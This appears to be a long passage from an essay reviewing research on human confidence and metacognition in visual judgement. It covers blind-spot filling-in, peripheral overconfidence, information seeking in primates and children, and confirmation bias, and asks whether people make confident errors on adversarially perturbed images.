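Suppose Ann and Ben each label 100 images and get 80 right. Ann reports 80% confidence every time. Ben reports 85% on the 80 images he gets right and 60% on the 20 he gets wrong, which also averages 80%. Both are well calibrated overall, but only Ben is less confident when he is wrong. If each could withdraw 20 answers, Ben would remove all his errors, while Ann would have to pick at random and would remove about four. If Ben added 10 points to every rating, he would become overconfident but could still find his errors just as easily.

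Counting any rating above 70% as confident gives four cases:

| | Ann | Ben | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 80 | 80 | None |
| Right and doubtful | 0 | 0 | A check wastes some time |
| Wrong and doubtful | 0 | 20 | A check may correct the error |
| Wrong and confident | 20 | 0 | The observer has no reason to check |

Confident errors matter most here. A person who confidently mistakes something else for a crab is making the same kind of error as the network that labels an elephant a clock. A perturbation that only made people doubtful would do about as much harm as blur, which people cope with by looking again.

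Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the evidence for "cat" on a picture of a cat averages m, with a standard deviation of 1, and the observer answers "dog" when the evidence falls below zero. Suppose the observer feels confident whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from zero. If m is 1, the observer is confident about 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. If easier pictures raise m to 2 and nothing else changes, the gap widens to 86% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones.

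To allow for this, researchers compare two quantities, d′ and meta-d′. d′ is the distance between the average evidence from the two categories, in standard deviations, which is 2m in this model. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the real observer's does. If the two are equal, the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. People's ratings usually use less, according to *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026), a review of more than 50 studies in which confidence and accuracy did not change together.

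### When confidence follows the evidence

Monkeys can't rate their confidence, but they can show that they are unsure by taking a small, certain reward instead of answering. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009), monkeys judged whether a patch of moving dots was drifting left or right. The share of dots that moved together ranged from none to about half. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. A right answer earned a large drop of juice, and a wrong one brought no juice and a short timeout. On a random half of the trials, the monkey could instead look at a third target, which always earned a smaller drop. This target appeared during the delay, so the monkey saw the dots before it knew whether it could opt out.

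If a large drop is worth R to the monkey and a small one r, it should gamble only when its chance p of being right satisfies

pR > r, or p > r/R

In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) fitted this rule to two monkeys. One behaved as if it took the sure reward whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 63%, and the other as if its limit was 59%.

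Both monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. They could have learned to do that by treating weak motion as a signal to play safe, without assessing their own judgement. But when they were offered the sure reward and turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it wasn't offered. Kiani and Shadlen found this improvement even when they replayed exactly the same dots. The monkeys must therefore have been using something internal that varied from trial to trial, such as how clear the motion seemed.

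Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, may carry information about confidence in a decision. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from neurons in this area that help monkeys form decisions. Shortly before a monkey answered, the activity of these neurons also indicated whether the answer would be correct.

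Most changes to a picture raise or lower people's confidence and accuracy together. According to Rahnev's review, higher contrast raises both and added noise lowers both. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), 145 people sorted noisy ImageNet photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence in each of about 14,500 answers as low, medium or high. The paper's method gives confident answers more weight when it combines them with a network's, which makes sense only if confident answers are right more often than doubtful ones. Reznik and colleagues' participants also agreed with the majority more often when they said they were certain.

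*Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task* (Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi, 2025) tested metacognitive sensitivity with photographs of beaches, deserts, forests and mountains. Twelve people saw two photographs for 50 milliseconds each. A grey disc hid the middle of one, and the other showed only the middle. Participants named both scenes and then said which answer they were more confident about.

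People could name half the scenes from a visible ring 0.3 degrees wide when they were more confident about the photograph with the hidden middle, but they needed a ring about 1.6 degrees wide when they were less confident about it. The other type of photograph gave a similar result. People therefore had some sense of how well they had done on a particular picture that didn't depend only on how much of it they could see.

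Confidence can follow the evidence and still be badly calibrated. People tend to overestimate their chances on hard decisions and underestimate them on easy ones. Khalvati and colleagues argue that this needn't be a fault. If people get 90% of easy pictures and 60% of hard ones right, see equal numbers of each, and can't tell which is which, a sensible estimate is 75% every time. That is too low for the easy pictures and too high for the hard ones, but it looks like an error only to the experimenter, who knows how hard each picture is.

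*Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions* (2025) compared people with an ideal observer, using published data and two new studies, and found that people were underconfident in perceptual tasks.

### Trusting what the brain has filled in

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice a hole there, even with the other eye closed, because the brain fills it in to match the surroundings. The eye sends the brain no information about that part of the scene, so the blind spot is a good place to test whether people know when they are uncertain.

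Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, showed people two striped discs, one on each side of a central mark. A disc could have a small patch of crosswise stripes in the middle, and participants had to pick the disc whose stripes were unbroken. Special glasses showed each disc to only one eye. At the same place on the screen, a disc could be shown either to the eye whose blind spot covered its middle or to the other eye, which could see all of it. In the first experiment, people chose correctly 98.8% of the time when a patch was visible.

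In the key trials, both discs looked unbroken, but the middle of one lay in the blind spot. That disc could be hiding a patch, while the other was certainly unbroken. People favoured the filled-in disc, although they should have chosen the fully visible one if they could tell the two apart, or chosen at random if they couldn't. The table shows how much more likely they were to choose a disc shown in the blind spot, or at a nearby place in the same half of that eye's view, than one shown to the other eye.

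| Experiment | People | Blind spot | Nearby places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15.0% | |
| 2 | 27 | 12.5% | 6.6% (above) |
| 3 | 24 | 13.2% | 2.9% (nearer the centre), 4.8% (further out) |
| 4: pick the disc with the patch | 25 | −7.7% | |
| 5: no visible patches above the blind spot | 24 | 14.5% | 5.8% (above) |

The combined data show a 13.8% preference for the disc at the blind spot (95% interval 10.8% to 16.8%). The controls rule out several simple explanations. Vision is somewhat sharper in the outer half of each eye's view, which may explain the weaker preference at nearby places but not the extra preference at the blind spot. People weren't just drawn to the blind spot either, because when they had to find the patch in Experiment 4, they tended to choose the other disc.

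Experiment 5 tested whether people had learned during the session that patches never appeared at the blind spot. The researchers showed no patches above the blind spot either. If people were relying on this learning, they should have favoured both places equally, but the preference was again much stronger at the blind spot.

Ehinger and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The filled-in stripes may look stronger because the retina around the blind spot is more sensitive. Alternatively, the brain may predict what each part of the scene contains and lose confidence when incoming signals don't match. The blind spot sends no signals, so none can conflict with the prediction there.

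The better defence of trusting a filled-in pattern more than one in full view is that vision so far from the fovea is noisy. A fully visible disc may occasionally seem to have a faint flaw, while the filled-in middle never does. People would then be treating a lack of evidence for a patch as evidence that there was no patch. A lifetime of experience is a weaker defence. The brain's guess about the blind spot is probably right nearly all the time, since most surfaces continue as they began, but that would only justify trusting the filled-in pattern almost as much as the visible one.

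The effect appeared in all five experiments, but it is modest and comes from a selected group. Of the 175 people who took part, 56 failed a screening test, and the researchers analysed data from 100. They added nine people to Experiment 2 after results from the first 18 were inconclusive about whether the blind spot differed from the place above it, although Experiments 3 and 5 also found a difference between locations. Participants never rated their confidence, so the experiments show which disc they preferred as an example of unbroken stripes, not how sure they felt.

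Evidence from other gaps in vision is mixed. The centre of the fovea lacks the receptors that work in the dark, so it is blind in dim light and the brain fills it in. Gloriani and Schütz (2019) found that people still preferred to judge a pattern there rather than one further out, even when the filling-in hid a break in the pattern. But people showed the same preference in good light, so they may just trust the centre of their vision. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports overconfidence in twilight conditions and suggests that a general preference for filled-in information may contribute to it.

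When one object hides part of another, the brain also completes the hidden part, but *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* finds that people are less sure of the result. One difference is that people can see the object in front, so they know something is missing.

### Overconfidence at the edge of vision

People are more inclined to report seeing something that isn't there in peripheral vision than in central vision. Some researchers take this as a sign that people overestimate how much they see in the periphery. Consistent with this, Odegaard and colleagues (2018) found that people were overconfident about peripheral shapes when other shapes closely surrounded them.

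Studies that compare confidence at matched accuracy don't all agree. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021) had people judge the tilt of stripes, and adjusted the difficulty for each person until central and peripheral accuracy were about equal. People were then less confident about what they saw in the periphery. Pruitt and colleagues (2024) found no gap between confidence and accuracy at 10 to 40 degrees from the center of gaze.

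In Sharvashidze and colleagues' experiment with photographs of scenes, the bias went the other way. Participants felt equally sure of their answers from the middle and the outer part of a photograph only when they were considerably more accurate with the middle. For instance, if they named 50% of scenes correctly from the outer part, they had to name about 82% correctly from the middle to feel equally sure. The same participants' confidence separated their better answers from their worse ones, so good metacognitive sensitivity doesn't prevent overconfidence.

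The researchers suggest that people have learned what each part of their vision is good for. Peripheral vision is poor for threading a needle, for example, but useful for recognising a forest or a beach at a glance. If so, people were applying a rule that works well in everyday life to an experiment where it doesn't quite fit. There are also simpler explanations. The photographs with a hidden middle filled a much larger area, which may have made people feel that they had seen more. Filling-in may have added to that impression, and informative features such as the outline of a mountain often lie away from the middle of a photograph. With 12 participants and one task, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

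### Neglect of contrary evidence

Zylberberg and colleagues (2012) found that when people chose between two options, their choices depended on the evidence for both, but their confidence depended only on the evidence for the one they chose. If the same is true of someone deciding whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog, a person who answers "cat" would ignore the signs of a dog when judging how sure to be, although those signs should lower their confidence.

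If so, strengthening the evidence on both sides should make people more confident without making them more accurate. Koizumi and colleagues (2015) overlaid two sets of stripes, one leaning left and one leaning right, and asked which had the higher contrast. People were more confident when both sets had high contrast, even when accuracy was matched. Rahnev's review includes dozens of similar results with various kinds of stimuli, and a few opposite ones.

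The results are solid, but Rahnev doubts the explanation. Picking which of two circles contains more dots is fairly easy when they have 100 and 80, and almost hopeless when they have 100 and 99. Rahnev simulated an observer who estimates the number of dots in each circle with some random error.

| | 100 against 80 | 100 against 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 83% | 52% |
| Confident, if confidence depends only on the larger estimate | 27% | 43% |
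| Confident, if it depends on the difference between the estimates | 64% | 48% |

People are less confident on the harder task, whereas an observer who ignored the losing circle would be more confident on it, so people can't be ignoring contrary evidence completely. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) compared 13 models of confidence on three experiments, and the model based on complete neglect of contrary evidence ranked twelfth, eleventh and second.

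Rahnev favours another explanation, called variance neglect, in which people don't fully allow for how variable their evidence is. In the bell-curve model, suppose the evidence has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observer feels confident when it is more than 1.5 away from zero. The observer is right on 84% of trials and confident on 31%. Doubling both the average and the standard deviation leaves accuracy at 84%, but if the observer keeps the limit at 1.5, confident answers rise to 64% of trials and confident errors from 0.6% to 4%.

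Results from image classifiers also support this account. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* tested three networks and found that stronger stimuli raised their confidence even when accuracy was matched, as in people. Their confidence rose because their internal evidence became more spread out, without any rule for ignoring contrary evidence.

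Khalvati and colleagues argue that observers' confidence in such experiments can be reasonable. People and monkeys often practise with steady evidence and then face more variable evidence without warning. Extreme signals were rare during practice and nearly always pointed to the right answer, so it is reasonable to trust them until experience shows otherwise. Their model makes the best use of what it has learned and still becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate. Rahnev replies that the model produces this effect through variance neglect. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since Khalvati and colleagues explain why the mechanism Rahnev describes might be reasonable.

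This defence would apply even more strongly to adversarial images. People have spent their lives looking at scenes that nobody designed pixel by pixel to mislead them, so a sensible observer would have good reason to trust strong signs of a crab, even if a perturbation had produced them.

In another study covered in Rahnev's review, Baldassi and colleagues (2006) showed people up to 16 striped patches, one tilted and the rest upright, and asked which way the tilted one leaned. With more patches, people made more errors and were more confident in them. People's impressions of the patches are noisy, so when there are many, one is likely to look strongly tilted by chance, and people take it for the target. An adversarial search also picks an extreme case from a great many, but deliberately.

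Directly disturbing the visual cortex doesn't necessarily make an observer feel that anything is wrong. Magnetic pulses to the back of the head made people less accurate but more confident, and Fetsch and colleagues (2014) found the same effect in monkeys when they electrically stimulated a brain area that processes motion.

### Confidence on adversarial images

No published study seems to have measured how well people's confidence separates right from wrong answers on photographs with small adversarial perturbations. The forced-choice experiments can't show this, because confident errors and guesses can produce the same totals. If 30% of people answer "snake" to a perturbed picture of a spider and the rest answer "spider", perhaps 30% clearly saw a snake, or perhaps 60% couldn't tell what it was and guessed, with half of them choosing "snake". Veerabadran and colleagues' classification tasks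 have the same problem, because they also offered only the original category and the target.

Some researchers have used response times to infer confidence. Based partly on how quickly people answered, Elsayed and colleagues suggest that their perturbations made people less confident when the picture showed one of the two animals they could choose from, and more confident when it showed neither. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images near the boundaries between a network's categories and found that response times were correlated with how much people disagreed about an image. But response times are least useful when confidence and accuracy diverge, which are the cases that matter here. Rahnev's review shows that in those cases, response times sometimes follow confidence, sometimes follow accuracy, and sometimes fall in between.

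Participants in *SCOOTER* (2025) rated on a five-point scale whether images looked modified, but someone can notice that a picture has been retouched and still be sure that it shows a dog. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) asked 32 people to classify 102 heavily altered pictures and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper calls these pictures adversarial attacks, but they came from preset transformations rather than a search for changes that cause errors.

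Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to testing this. Three team members labelled adversarially attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. Their high-confidence labels were typically right, so the ratings were somewhat informative, although many of their low-confidence labels were right too. However, the researchers describe people as confident in their errors on the deceptive pictures, which people and the network mislabelled in the same way.

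This is the best available evidence that adversarial changes can cause confident errors in people, but it is weak. The labellers knew what the study was about and were told to choose "low" only if the label was very hard to work out. The button mentioned clarity as well as confidence, so "high" may have meant little more than that the picture looked clear. The researchers also didn't calculate metacognitive sensitivity.

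The bell-curve model suggests what a proper measurement might find. As before, the observer is confident when the evidence is more than 1 away from zero.

| Average evidence for the right answer | Wrong answers | Confident among right answers | Confident among wrong answers | Confident errors, out of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a brief glance) | 16% | 59% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.8 (a weak perturbation) | 21% | 53% | 17% | 4% |
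| 0 (no useful evidence left) | 50% | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| −1 (evidence for the wrong answer) | 84% | 14% | 59% | 50% |

A weak perturbation, about as effective as those from standard networks, adds about five errors per hundred trials, and the observer would doubt roughly three quarters of those wrong answers. If the perturbation is strong enough to make the evidence favor the wrong answer, the observer is surer when wrong than when right, because confidence comes from the same misleading evidence as the answer.

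The model leaves out other cues that can affect confidence, such as the effort of answering or what people believe about their own ability. People can also often see larger perturbations, and an odd texture might make them doubt an animal they would otherwise have accepted. An experiment like Gaziv and colleagues' would show which effect is stronger if it asked people how confident they were after each answer. On pictures that most people get wrong, the model predicts that the few who still answer "dog" will be less sure than the many who answer "crab". If visible oddities are enough to make people suspicious, those who answer "crab" should have doubts as well.

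## Whether uncertain people seek better evidence

Noticing doubt and acting on it are different abilities. Someone who suspects that an animal isn't a crab can look again, or can press "crab" anyway and move on. In experiments, people tend to look again more often when they are less confident, but some hardly ever do and others do almost every time. After a confident choice, people also tend to discount evidence against it, even when that evidence is in front of them.

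### When another look is worth its cost

Suppose an observer believes that their answer has a chance p of being right, and expects another look to raise that chance to q. If a right answer is worth V more than a wrong one, they should look again when

(q − p)V > the cost of looking

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points (V = 10) and taking another look loses 1 point. A look that raises the chance of answering correctly from 0.6 to 0.9 gains 3 points on average, so the observer should take it. A look that raises it from 0.95 to 0.97 gains only 0.2 points, so they shouldn't.

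The value of q depends on how reliable the new look is and on whether it could change the answer. Suppose someone must choose between "cat" and "dog", and a new look gives the right answer 90% of the time. Someone who is 60% sure of "cat" should accept whichever answer the new look gives, so q is 0.9. Someone who is 95% sure gains nothing from the same look, because even if it gave "dog", their belief in "cat" would fall only to 68% and they would still answer "cat".

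Because p and q are the observer's own beliefs, this rule does not protect against confident mistakes. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a perturbed picture of a dog shows a crab. They would expect even a look that was certain to reveal the truth to gain them only half a point, so they would not give up 1 point for it, although it would have gained them 10. With these payoffs, nobody who is more than 90% sure has a reason to look again, whether they are right or wrong.

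The rule also implies that an unsure observer can be right not to look longer. If a photograph is so blurred that a longer look won't help, q equals p, and it is sensible to guess.

### People who can buy a second look

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), participants saw eight coloured shapes for 200 milliseconds and judged whether their average colour was more red or more blue. On three quarters of the trials, they could then give up one point to see a slightly easier version before giving a final answer. A right final answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, a difference of 10 points.

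The 15 people in the analysis paid for a second look on 43% of the trials that offered one, and did so more often when the colours were harder to judge. The researchers took confidence ratings from the trials without that option and compared them with the rate of second looks across eight versions of the task. People looked again more often in the versions that made them less confident, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty, speed and accuracy.

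An earlier paper from the same group, *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy more directly. It compared weak but consistent evidence with evidence that was stronger on average but more variable. People were equally accurate with both, but less confident with the variable evidence and more likely to ask for more information before answering. The first experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result.

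People's lower confidence on the variable displays is surprising, because variance neglect, described earlier, should make people more confident when evidence varies more. Perhaps they noticed that the evidence was mixed and took this as a sign of difficulty. In the 2019 experiment, people again looked more often at the variable displays, but their confidence ratings didn't differ between the two conditions. The earlier paper therefore provides the best evidence that confidence itself prompts people to look.

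Desender and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a program to tell confident trials from doubtful ones, using only trials without the option to look again. On the other trials, the program could predict whether a person would choose to look again, but only from activity about 350 to 700 milliseconds after the first answer. Some of the doubt that leads people to check may therefore arise after they have pressed a button. Most experiments on adversarial images record only one answer, which doubt arising this late could not affect.

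People also check more when they feel unsure even if their doubt is a poor sign that they are wrong. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but they were more willing to pay to learn the truth when they felt less sure. People in this position will often check headlines they judged correctly and leave their mistakes unchecked.

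*Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is less evidence about how lasting overconfidence affects people's search for information. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* compared people with no relevant knowledge, a little, or more as they diagnosed diseases. Those with a little knowledge were overconfident, and they asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than those with none and 22 points less often than those with more.

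### Apes, monkeys and young children

Researchers have also tested whether animals and young children check before they choose. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (Jordan, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) describes as pioneering an experiment in which an experimenter hid food in one of two tubes, either in full view of an ape or behind a screen. The ape could then bend down and look through the tubes before touching one. Later versions used three tubes and tested more chimpanzees, as well as children aged about two and a half, who searched for stickers. All three groups looked into the tubes more often when they hadn't seen the food or sticker being hidden.

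Looking also helped them. These are the results when the screen had blocked their view:

| | Right when they looked first | Right when they didn't | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and orangutans (6 tested) | 83% | 45% | 50% |
| Chimpanzees (11 tested) | 82% | 46% | 33% |
| Children (12 tested) | 97% | 30% | 33% |

Three of the chimpanzees and two of the children never looked, although they had no way of knowing where the reward was. Impulsiveness may be one reason, since an ape that can reach the tubes at once may grab one whether or not it knows where the food is. When the experimenter made the apes in the two-tube version wait five seconds before choosing, they looked more often, and their success rate when they hadn't seen the food being hidden rose from 67% to 81%.

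Many monkeys behave similarly. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports a test of 120 monkeys, each of which made only one choice, so none could learn the strategy during the experiment. Monkeys whose view had been blocked tended to go to a central spot from which they could see into both hiding places. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, nine of ten monkeys looked more often when they couldn't tell where the food had gone. They stopped looking as soon as they had enough information in an average of 63% of trials.

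These animals may not be aware that they don't know, because a hungry animal could do much the same by following a simple rule, such as "search until you see food". The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* concludes that the experiment with one choice per monkey isn't strong evidence of metacognition by itself, because it doesn't rule out enough other explanations.

Other results that Jordan and colleagues describe fit the simple rule less well. Apes checked less often after an experimenter shook the tubes, which presumably let them hear where the food was. Chimpanzees and orangutans looking for a tool they needed peeked over a barrier more often when they hadn't already seen the tools. In the original two-tube experiment, apes that had found one tube empty chose the other without looking into it 27% of the time, because they had worked out where the food must be.

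Capuchin monkeys show that an animal can seek information without seeking the right information. In one version of an experiment by Jordan and colleagues, 16 monkeys had to find the only cup out of four that contained food and had no lid. They could see the lids by peeking from above and the food by peeking from below. They peeked more often when small screens hid the cups, but they didn't choose the view that would supply what they were missing. They found the right cup on 38% of trials when they had taken the necessary peek and 34% when they had taken a less useful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

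### Where people look next

People usually look again by moving their eyes. In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016) tested how well people choose where to look. Participants had to categorize patterns that became visible only where they looked. Their eye movements depended on what they had already seen and what they knew about the patterns.

However, participants did markedly better when a computer program chose the most informative locations for them. Some of that difference came from blurry perception, inaccurate eye movements and prior biases. Yang and colleagues estimate that the participants' choice of locations was itself about 70% efficient.

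A good search also has to take time and effort into account. Ahmad, Huang and Yu (2014), in *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing*, modelled people's eye movements as a compromise between responding quickly, avoiding errors and moving the eyes less. Their model predicted people's behaviour in a search task better than earlier models, including one in which people try to gain as much information as possible. Several times a second, then, people seem to apply something like the rule for a further look, probably without thinking about it.

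A wrong first impression can also misdirect the search for evidence. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people tend to choose evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who takes a perturbed dog for a crab might therefore look at the parts that resemble claws and miss a patch of fur. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't use perturbed photographs.

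### When doubt and checking come apart

In Desender and colleagues' experiment, one participant paid for a second look on 2% of trials and another on 94%. The experiment found no clear relationship between how often people paid and their overall confidence or accuracy, but with 15 participants it could only have detected a strong one. The participants who rarely took a second look may have been as unsure as the others but expected it to help less, or they may have disliked paying.

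Some people seem to act on their doubts less than others do. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, confidence predicts checking best in people whose confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. The link tends to be weaker in people prone to dogmatic beliefs, who may therefore feel unsure without checking.

People don't always search most when they know least, either. In *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, people tried to recall the names that went with faces, then chose which names to look up. They looked up names for faces they had already studied about 28 percentage points more often than names for new faces, though individuals varied a lot. They may have expected to learn more from a name they half remembered, which would fit the rule, since a bigger improvement is worth more.

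People and animals also sometimes check when they have no obvious doubt. In the three-tube experiment, chimpanzees that had found the food on their first look kept looking half the time. In *An assessment of memory awareness in tufted capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Basile, Hampton and colleagues, 2008), four of five capuchins searched every time, even when they had watched the experimenter hide the food. Jordan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had taught them to search whenever they saw the tubes. People have similar habits, such as checking for a passport they clearly remember packing.

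These habits can look wasteful, but they can catch mistakes that doubt would miss. Suppose a share w of someone's confident answers are wrong, and a check would correct all of them. Checking every confident answer is then worthwhile if

wV > the cost of a check

If a mistake is 10 times as bad as the effort of getting better evidence, seeking that evidence for confident answers is worthwhile only if more than 10% of them are wrong. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, as it might be for someone reading an X-ray, it is worthwhile once more than 0.1% are wrong. The person needs to know only roughly how often confident answers are wrong, not which ones.

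### Evidence that arrives after a confident choice

Even people who get better evidence may not use it. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, showed people a cloud of moving dots for 350 milliseconds and asked whether it was drifting left or right. Participants answered, rated their confidence, then saw a second cloud and answered again. The second cloud always drifted in the same direction as the first, so it gave anyone who had made a mistake a chance to correct it.

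The researchers raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy by making more dots move in both directions. They had 5% of the dots move the wrong way in one condition and 15% in the other, and adjusted the number moving the right way to keep the task equally difficult. In their first study, with 28 people, this raised average confidence by only about two percentage points. But people whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69).

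Confident people can have a good reason not to change their minds. If their first evidence was strong, it should take more to overturn it, as with the person who was 95% sure of "cat". They are biased only if they give the new evidence less weight than it deserves. In a second study, with 23 people, Rollwage and colleagues separated these explanations by the different patterns of response times they predict. They used a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit and triggers an answer. The researchers found signs of both, but the bias had the larger effect.

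A third study recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 25 people. A program learned from the first cloud how activity differed before "left" and "right" answers, then tracked the same signals while people watched the second cloud. After a confident choice, the signals moved readily towards the chosen direction when the new evidence supported it, but hardly moved towards the other direction when the evidence contradicted it.

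The brain recordings are not conclusive. Contradictory evidence appeared only after mistakes, so those trials may have differed in other ways, such as how well people were concentrating. Participants also had no choice about seeing the second cloud, and someone who has chosen to look again may take the new evidence more seriously. Rollwage and colleagues add that ignoring contrary evidence can be useful when it is misleading, though in their task it was never misleading.

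The neglected evidence may still reach the brain. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* found that evidence contradicting an earlier choice had less influence on people's next judgement, but found no sign that their brains encoded it less precisely. If the same is true of pictures, someone who wrongly sees a crab may have the visual information needed to correct the mistake but not use it.

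### What a longer look corrects

People correct nearly all their mistakes about familiar objects in unusual positions when they have more time. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used computer models of 51 objects to make pictures of each one upright and rotated. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, with a mask shown afterward. They then chose between the correct name and a wrong one based on a network's predictions. Later they saw the same pictures with no time limit.

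Without a time limit, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, about the same as for the upright ones. When the images were shown only briefly, accuracy fell much more for rotated objects than for upright ones. People's accuracy on rotated objects then approached that of five leading image classifiers of the time, the best of which scored 70.1%, but hurried people and the classifiers made different mistakes.

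The two conditions differed in more than time. When there was no time limit, there was also no mask, and people could see the two possible names along with the picture. Checking whether an odd shape could be a chair is easier than working out what it is. Participants had also seen each picture once before, though Ollikka and colleagues think this made little difference because the task was so easy.

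Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how viewing time affects recognition, using a much larger set of photographs. Participants saw pictures of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then chose each object's name from 50 categories. The study collected 200,382 answers to 4,771 pictures. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest presentation at which at least half the participants name the object correctly.

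People recognized most of the pictures after only a brief flash. The harder ones tended to show objects that were unusual, poorly lit or partly hidden. Online participants were right about 90% of the time after 10 seconds, while 12 people in a laboratory, who saw 200 of the pictures, were right nearly every time. Mayo and colleagues attributed the difference to distraction. If so, people with ten seconds and few distractions rarely make lasting mistakes about familiar objects in ordinary photographs. However, the researchers had cropped the pictures around the objects, so participants didn't have to find them in a cluttered scene.

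Smaller perturbations were enough to fool a standard network on the pictures that people took longer to recognise, so those pictures may be a good place to start searching for human failures. But finding a failure there would be less surprising than finding one on a picture that people recognise instantly, because the hard pictures may already be close to a boundary between categories.

Extra viewing time seems to help people less with adversarial perturbations than with unusual poses. Even without a time limit, people still confused cats and dogs in some perturbed images, and perturbations from adversarially trained networks worked about as well at 800 milliseconds as at 100.

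However, people may still answer quickly when they have no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues' participants took 2.0 seconds on average, and someone who is confidently wrong may answer sooner than someone in doubt. A longer look might not correct the mistakes that remain, or people may never have tried to correct them.

An experimenter could test whether people stop looking at perturbed pictures too soon by letting some stop when they like and making others look for a fixed time. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) did something similar with ordinary scenes. In one task, people explored a scene and pressed a key once they felt they understood it. In another, the scene disappeared after two or four eye movements and they had to describe it.

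### Looking longer and getting new evidence

Looking longer at a photograph of an animal gives the viewer more samples of the same pixels. Someone who walks around the real animal, touches it or asks its owner gets evidence that the photograph doesn't contain. This new evidence matters most when the photograph is misleading.

Suppose the evidence for the right answer from one glance is

a + b + n

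where a is what the object usually provides, b is peculiar to one picture or viewpoint, and n is random variation from glance to glance. The viewer averages the evidence and is right if the result is above zero. Let a be 1, and let n vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. From a new viewpoint, b also varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a misleading picture, a perturbation has made b equal to −2.

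| What the viewer does | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Glances once at the misleading picture | 16% |
| Glances five times at the misleading picture | 1% |
| Glances once at that picture and once from each of four new viewpoints | 84% |

Repeated glances at the same picture average out the noise n but leave the bias b unchanged, so the viewer becomes more and more confident in the wrong answer. New viewpoints average out b as well. The figures apply only if nobody has tampered with the new views. If the pattern were painted on the animal, it might mislead the viewer from several directions, and touching the animal would be a better check.

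Some actions fall between looking longer and getting new evidence. For example, moving closer to a screen provides no new evidence about the animal in the picture, but it can change what people see, as it does with hybrid images. It may also make a perturbation visible as an odd texture.

Asking other people helps only if they know something the viewer doesn't. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung note in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* that recent models give confidence a leading role in how people seek and use advice. But a viewer's confidence doesn't show whether an adviser is likely to make the same mistake. People tend to misidentify the same pictures, so asking ten people who have all seen the same perturbed photograph of a dog may be little better than asking one. It would be more useful to ask one person who has seen the dog itself.

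| Cause of the mistake | A longer look at the same picture | New evidence about the object | Someone else's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glance was too short | Usually corrects it | Usually corrects it | Helps if they looked for longer |
| The viewer doesn't know the category | Little help | Little help | An expert can correct it |
| The picture leaves out the necessary detail | Little help | Usually corrects it | Helps if they have seen the object or a better picture |
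| The picture contains misleading evidence | May make the viewer surer of the mistake | Usually exposes it | Little help if they have seen only the same picture |

None of these experiments on checking used adversarial perturbations, but the same methods would work with them. Participants could name a perturbed animal, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to pay for a longer look at the same picture or for a second photograph of the same animal. The rule predicts that people who are sure they see a crab will buy neither. Those in doubt should prefer the second photograph, unless they think they only needed more time. If they bought the longer look and still answered "crab", they would have noticed their doubt and acted on it, but chosen evidence that couldn't correct the mistake.
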